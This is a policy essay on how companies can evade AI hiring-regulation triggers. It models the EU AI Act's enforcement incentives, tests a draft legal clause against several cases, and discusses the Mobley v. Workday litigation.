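The effects of burden of proof, detection and penalties multiply one another. Imagine a European vendor of hiring software with an annual turnover of €40 million. Complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules would cost it €400,000, while claiming the filter would cost €10,000 for a lawyer to write the file. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act caps fines for breaching providers' duties at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is lower, so this vendor risks a fine of at most €1.2 million. If it loses, it has to pay the fine and still comply, at a total cost of up to €1.6 million.

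The chance of losing is the chance that the authority examines the system, times the chance that it wins once it does. Suppose the authority wins half of its cases when it has to prove that the system is high-risk, and 90 percent when the vendor has to prove that it isn't. The filter is worth claiming as long as

10,000 + (chance of losing) × 1,600,000 < 400,000,

which is true up to a chance of about 24 percent.

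| Arrangement | Chance of examination | Chance of losing | Expected cost of claiming the filter | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority relies on complaints and must prove its case | 4% | 2% | €42,000 | Claim |
| The same, with the fine doubled | 4% | 2% | €66,000 | Claim |
| The same as the first, but the vendor must prove its case | 4% | 3.6% | €67,600 | Claim |
| Authority examines 30% of registered systems and must prove its case | 30% | 15% | €250,000 | Claim |
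| The same, with the fine doubled | 30% | 15% | €430,000 | Comply |
| Authority examines 30%, and the vendor must prove its case | 30% | 27% | €442,000 | Comply |

When the authority examines very few systems, neither doubling the fine nor reversing the burden of proof makes the vendor comply. Once it examines three in ten, either change is enough. Increasing detection should therefore come first. Cheaper compliance also helps. In the fourth row, the vendor would comply if doing so cost less than about €224,000.

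These figures assume that a vendor that loses pays the maximum fine. If the authority proves that the system is high-risk but can't prove that the vendor meant to circumvent the rules, the vendor only has to comply late. Its expected cost in the last row then drops from €442,000 to €118,000, which again makes it cheaper to claim the filter. Article 80's intent condition therefore cancels the combined effect of the other two levers, at least for a vendor that can write a plausible file.

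Real vendors also care about their reputation, and some customers will refuse to buy a ranking tool that its maker calls a minor aid. Others will prefer such a tool, for the reason given above.

### Small firms, secrets and unread registers

Critics usually object that small companies can't afford duties like these. The €100 for registration is hardly a burden, but proving that a score made no difference is expensive. A landlord with twelve applicants can't run an experiment to show this, so a presumption that the score mattered would apply to him whether or not it was true. One remedy is to accept simpler evidence from people who can't produce anything stronger, such as records of which applications they opened.

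Lower penalties for small companies are a less convincing remedy. The July 2026 amendments extended the lower maximum fines to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties falls from €15 million to €3 million. A vendor with ten employees can score a million applicants, and the EDPB and EDPS pointed out that headcount may be a poor indicator of the harm an AI system can do.

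Companies also fear that disclosure will give away trade secrets, which is the reason SCHUFA gave for withholding its weights. This is a reasonable objection to publishing formulas, but a much weaker one to showing them to an authority that must keep them confidential, and registration requires neither formulas nor data. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, power to demand access to the systems it supervises and explanations of how they work, and limit what it can disclose in order to protect business secrets. The Office supervises only some systems, chiefly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. Confidentiality also means that rejected applicants and journalists have to trust the authority to examine the systems.

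The regulator may not read the register. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors found that member states made too little use of the tax information they were already exchanging. A register that nobody reads adds paperwork for honest firms without making examination more likely.

Reading this register wouldn't take many people, though. If each of the 1,485 companies registered three systems, and an official spent two hours comparing each entry with the provider's file, that would take 8,910 hours, or a year's work for five to six officials across the entire EU. Checking a random third of the entries, slightly more than the example above needed, would occupy two people for a year. Finding the vendors that never registered would take longer, because somebody would have to start from what employers are buying.

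## What would a trigger that resists redefinition say?

An official checks a register entry by comparing the product with a definition, so the result depends on the definition's wording. A lawmaker could use the clause below for the hiring system and similar software. No legislature has proposed it. It combines techniques that existing laws use separately, and it covers only the trigger, not the duties that follow.

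1. Outputs. This Act applies when software scores, ranks, labels, recommends or excludes a person and an organisation uses the result in a consequential decision about that person. The result's name, its weight and the involvement of a human reviewer make no difference.
2. Standing list. Sorting or filtering the applicants for a job, a loan or a home always counts as using the result.
3. Safe harbours. The Act does not apply to software that only adds up or sorts marks that people gave, checks spelling, translates, or finds records containing words that a user typed.
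4. Joining. Results and steps that contribute to one decision count as one use, whoever supplies them or carries them out. The organisation that takes the decision is responsible for the whole.
5. Avoidance. If an organisation rearranges a covered use, the Act still applies unless the new arrangement meaningfully alters how people are judged.
6. Proof. If software produced a result about a person before the decision, the organisation must show, from records it made at the time, that it did not use the result or that a safe harbour applies.

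### What each layer does

The list of outputs describes what software does to people, which a vendor can't change by rewriting its marketing. Colorado's 2026 Act uses a similar list: predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores "or other information". The Act also requires the output to materially influence the decision, a condition the clause drops.

A comment on New York City's draft rule supports dropping the requirement that a tool be the main influence on a decision. In a letter reproduced in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, explained that interview software often shows a personality score next to the candidate's other data. An employer can therefore point to the other data and argue that the score wasn't the main influence. BABL AI gains from a broad definition, but its description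 of the screen is easy to check.

The standing list stops employers from arguing that their recruiters saw a ranking but ignored it. Annex III of the EU's AI Act also names uses, but its filter lets providers argue that a listed system is harmless. The drawback of the clause's stricter version is that it covers an employer whose recruiters do ignore the ranking, until the employer switches it off.

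Colorado's safe harbours name technologies such as databases and calculators. The clause instead names tasks, because a vendor can call almost anything a database. A March 2026 draft of Colorado's law, the AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), excluded narrow data-processing tasks only if they did not "contribute to" a consequential decision. The legislature replaced those words with "materially influence", so the law does not cover a task that contributes only a little.

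The joining rule follows the European Commission's draft guidelines, which treat systems with joint outputs as one. It adds "or carries them out" to cover the people abroad, described in the catalogue by Yew and colleagues, who turn a model's output into decisions. The AI Act's preamble extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, but a firm could argue that only the person's decision, not the model's output, reached Europe.

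For split systems, Colorado treats the maker of a component as a developer unless someone built the component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". That protects an honest vendor of skills tags, but it also rewards one that never asks what its customers are building. The clause makes the employer responsible because the employer connected the parts.

The avoidance sentence uses the effects half of the American economic substance test and leaves out motive. The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly bans splitting a service to get around its thresholds.

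The burden of proof also follows that Act's presumption about large platforms. An employer that considers itself exempt needs records to prove it, unlike in Colorado.

### Testing the wording

| Case | Result | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The vendor calls the score an "insight" | Covered | "The result's name" |
| (b) An assistant approves each rejection | Covered | "the involvement of a human reviewer" |
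| (c) Three vendors supply the scorer in parts | Covered | "count as one use" |
| (d) The score's weight falls to 49 percent | Covered | "its weight" |
| A spreadsheet totals three interviewers' marks | Not covered | "marks that people gave" |
| A program translates CVs | Not covered | "translates" |
| A landlord's spreadsheet sorts twelve applicants by income | Covered, probably wrongly | "marks that people gave" |
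| A spam filter loses an application | Covered, wrongly | "excludes" |
| A recruiter searches 10,000 CVs for a word | Not covered, sometimes wrongly | "words that a user typed" |
| Staff apply a checklist that software wrote | Often not covered, wrongly | "a person" and "rearranges" |
| A recruiter privately asks a chatbot about a candidate | Covered on paper, but unworkable | "an organisation uses" |

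The trigger still covers all four rearrangements of the hiring system, without needing the avoidance sentence. Under arrangement (a), however, if the vendor really does turn recruiters away, the employer has all the duties but may be unable to get the data that an audit requires, because one sentence makes the organisation taking the decision responsible for the whole.

Joining matters most for the audit. Suppose the employer replaces its scorer with three successive filters, each of which passes women at 0.9 times the rate of men. An auditor who tests them separately finds three ratios above the usual 0.8 threshold. Together they pass women at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 times the rate of men, which is below the threshold.

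If three interviewers give Anna 7, 8 and 6, a spreadsheet that adds these up to 21 has technically scored a person, but the safe harbour for human marks exempts it. The exemption ends if the employer adds a mark from personality-testing software. The translation software is exempt as long as it only translates, even though a bad translation could describe a qualified nurse as a "care assistant" and lose her an interview.

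The landlord's problem is harder to fix. His spreadsheet ranks people using their incomes, which aren't marks that anyone gave. Changing the safe harbour to "figures that people entered" would exempt him, but it would also exempt a points formula applied to 10,000 online forms, because the applicants typed their own answers. BABL AI warned New York that such simple formulas can discriminate without any machine learning. An exemption for small numbers of applicants would help the landlord, but employers could then qualify for it by processing vacancies in small batches.

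Colorado exempts spam filters by name, and adding them to the safe harbours would fix that error. But each new safe harbour gives vendors another description to fit their products to. For example, a vendor could then sell a filter that treats weak applications as spam.

The search exemption covers some searches that should be audited. A recruiter who searches for "nursing licence" to fill a nursing post does no harm, but one who searches for the name of her own university excludes thousands of people without an audit. Without the exemption, every database search would be covered by the trigger. The word "only" narrows the exemption, since software that also ranks the matches by relevance does not qualify.

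The trigger's failure to cover the checklist is more serious. Suppose software studies an employer's past hires and writes ten yes-or-no questions. Assistants then answer the questions for all 10,000 applicants and invite those with the most yeses. The software has produced no result about any particular person. If the employer used a scorer before, the avoidance sentence probably applies, because the same software still sets the criteria. But an employer that never used a scorer hasn't rearranged anything, so the sentence doesn't apply. The lawmaker could compare the checklist with how the employer would otherwise have hired, but that again raises the question of which alternative to use.

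The clause also gives employers no credit for real human review, because the wording that defeats arrangement (b) applies no matter how careful the reviewer is. A lawmaker could keep that wording and reduce the duties for employers whose reviewers catch planted errors.

### The recruiter and the chatbot

Suppose a recruiter, using her own phone, pastes Anna's CV into a chatbot and asks whether Anna would fit in. The chatbot replies that Anna is capable but might leave soon, and the recruiter rejects her.

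The clause applies if "an organisation uses" the result. If that covers everything employees do at work, the employer breaks any duty to give advance notice as soon as the recruiter asks the chatbot, even though the employer never chose the tool. An auditor would have only one candidate and no log to examine. If the clause covers only authorised uses, the employer can avoid it, as in arrangement (a), by banning chatbots in the staff handbook instead of in a contract and not checking whether staff use them.

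A lawmaker could write "knew or should have known", but then no employer could be sure how much checking is enough. The burden of proof doesn't help, since it applies only once somebody shows that software produced a result, and the recruiter may be the only person who knows it did. Duties such as audits and notices suit systems that an organisation sets up deliberately, but not a question that a recruiter asks privately.

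### Clearer scope and outside assessors

Yew and colleagues would keep the AI Act's structure and close its gaps. They recommend that lawmakers state, in an amendment or in technical standards, that a system stays in scope when a firm adds human review or ordinary software. They also want standards that define genuine open-source release and explain how to count computation when a developer spreads training over many machines. They suggest that independent third parties assess risk for classification.

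They borrow that last idea partly from the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whose *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) criticises the Act for letting providers assess themselves under the filter. She also warned that firms might add a "token" human to escape liability.

Outside assessors would remove the provider's control over the first answer, but there may not be enough good ones. The Act's preamble limits their role for now because certifiers lack experience. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection in New York, arguing that no universal standards for auditors exist. As with registration, a vendor could avoid outside assessment by denying that its product belongs on the high-risk list.

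Yew and colleagues also mention a more drastic proposal, to rename the law a "Software Act" and cover traditional programs too. This would remove the incentive to disguise a model as a simple formula, though they doubt the public would support it.

### Precise rules under a binding principle

John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules give more certainty than principles when conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. When conduct is complex, changing and lucrative, he thinks principles give more certainty, because advisers can work around each precise rule. He would therefore write detailed rules as examples and let a general principle override them.

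Under this design, the safe harbours in the clause would illustrate which uses are exempt without guaranteeing an exemption. The vendor whose spam filter drops weak applicants would not be exempt, however closely its product matched the wording.

Braithwaite's best evidence comes from nursing homes, where he and Valerie Braithwaite found that Australian inspectors applying 31 broad standards agreed with one another more often than American inspectors applying hundreds of specific rules. This counts against the assumption that vague standards always produce inconsistent decisions. But the inspectors visited the homes and talked to staff and residents, while an employer that classifies its own software may never meet an inspector, in which case its lawyer would decide what the principle means.

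### "Controlling factor" and "principal basis"

Business groups want a narrower trigger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked New York to keep only the case in which an employer relies solely on the software, and to exclude automated searches of CVs for skills or experience. ADP, a large payroll and recruitment company, supported the three cases because they limited the law to tools that are the primary factor in a decision. According to Yew and colleagues, Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications, has proposed policies that cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor. In 2025 Virginia's legislature passed a bill that would have applied only when the AI's output was the "principal basis" for a decision, but the governor vetoed it as a burden on business.

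These groups argue that a narrow test leaves minor uses alone, and that software lets employers consider more people. The Chamber told New York that its draft would make businesses review fewer CVs during a labour shortage. Employers can also easily tell when a narrow test does not apply to them.

They can get outside it just as easily. The worker-side law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp predicted that employers would describe every use of a tool as part of a holistic inquiry in which no factor outweighs the others. It also objected that New York had dropped "or modify" from an earlier draft, which covered tools that could "overrule or modify" human conclusions. Under the Chamber's version, having a person click to confirm each rejection would probably be enough to avoid coverage. Even the original hiring system might fall outside, since a vendor could describe its scorer as an automated search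 of CVs for skills.

### Duties attached to outcomes

Discrimination law doesn't need to define an automated decision. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that excludes a protected group at a much higher rate, unless it can justify the practice. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants are over 40, and the recruiter reads applications from 140 of them and from 360 younger people. That is 3.5 percent of the older group and 6 percent of the younger one, a ratio of 0.58. All four rearrangements leave the same 500 people on top, so the ratio stays the same.

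The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

Workday argued that a software vendor isn't an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The test depends on the function, whether a person or software performs it.

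At the hearing, the judge asked about a tool that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer replied that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know about the screening. The judge concluded that without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

The case still involved defining the software's role. The ruling relied on the allegation that Workday's software took part in decisions and didn't simply apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", which is roughly the difference between the scorer and the spreadsheet. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over sue together because they alleged a common policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Each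 member of the group therefore has to show that the AI did one of those things to them.

More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that for most members there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says that it "made none of the decisions", and that applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear the motion on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

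Workday stated in filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That count includes rejections by people, so it is a better measure of the company's market size than of its AI's influence.

The plaintiffs also struggle to measure outcomes. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday produce its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data for legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). New York's law avoids that difficulty by requiring employers to publish audit results.

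The law is also unsettled. In March 2026 Judge Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute (HR Dive). She later refused Workday an immediate appeal. But an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*), so such cases now depend mainly on private plaintiffs and the states.

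### How the designs compare

| Design | Coverage | Predictability | Cost | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered clause | Wide, but misses typed searches and some software-written criteria | High for sorting and filtering, low for private chatbot use | High if every use carries every duty | Relabelling fails; concealment can work |
| Clearer AI Act with outside assessors (Yew and colleagues, Wachter) | Listed uses, including those with a human or software layer | Fairly high once standards exist | An assessment for each listed system | A vendor can still deny that its product is on the list |
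| Rules under a binding principle (Braithwaite) | Widest | Disputed | Cheap to write, expensive to inspect | Hard if inspectors visit, easy if they don't |
| Controlling factor or principal basis | Narrow | High for employers outside it | Lowest | Very easy |
| Outcome duties | Any hiring method, human or automated, but only for protected groups | Low until a court rules | Low at first, high in litigation | Relabelling fails; missing data can defeat a claim |

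A lawmaker can reduce the cost of the layered clause by varying the duties. Suppose 1,000 employers use scoring software, and 300 of them use it to sort or filter applicants. Full duties cost each employer $40,000, while notices and records alone cost $1,000. Imposing full duties on everyone costs $40 million, but limiting them to the 300 and requiring only notices and records from the rest costs $12.7 million. However, compliance costs then jump at the edge of the standing list. To avoid the full duties, an employer could replace its sorted list of applicants with red, amber and green labels, and its managers might still open only the greens.

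Only the outcome approach covers both the recruiter who uses a private chatbot and the prejudiced recruiter who uses no software. Its weakness is that applicants often can't show what happened to them, but the notices and records a trigger requires could supply that evidence. If the employers in Workday's case had kept the records the clause requires, the court could look up which of the 15,000 people the software scored.
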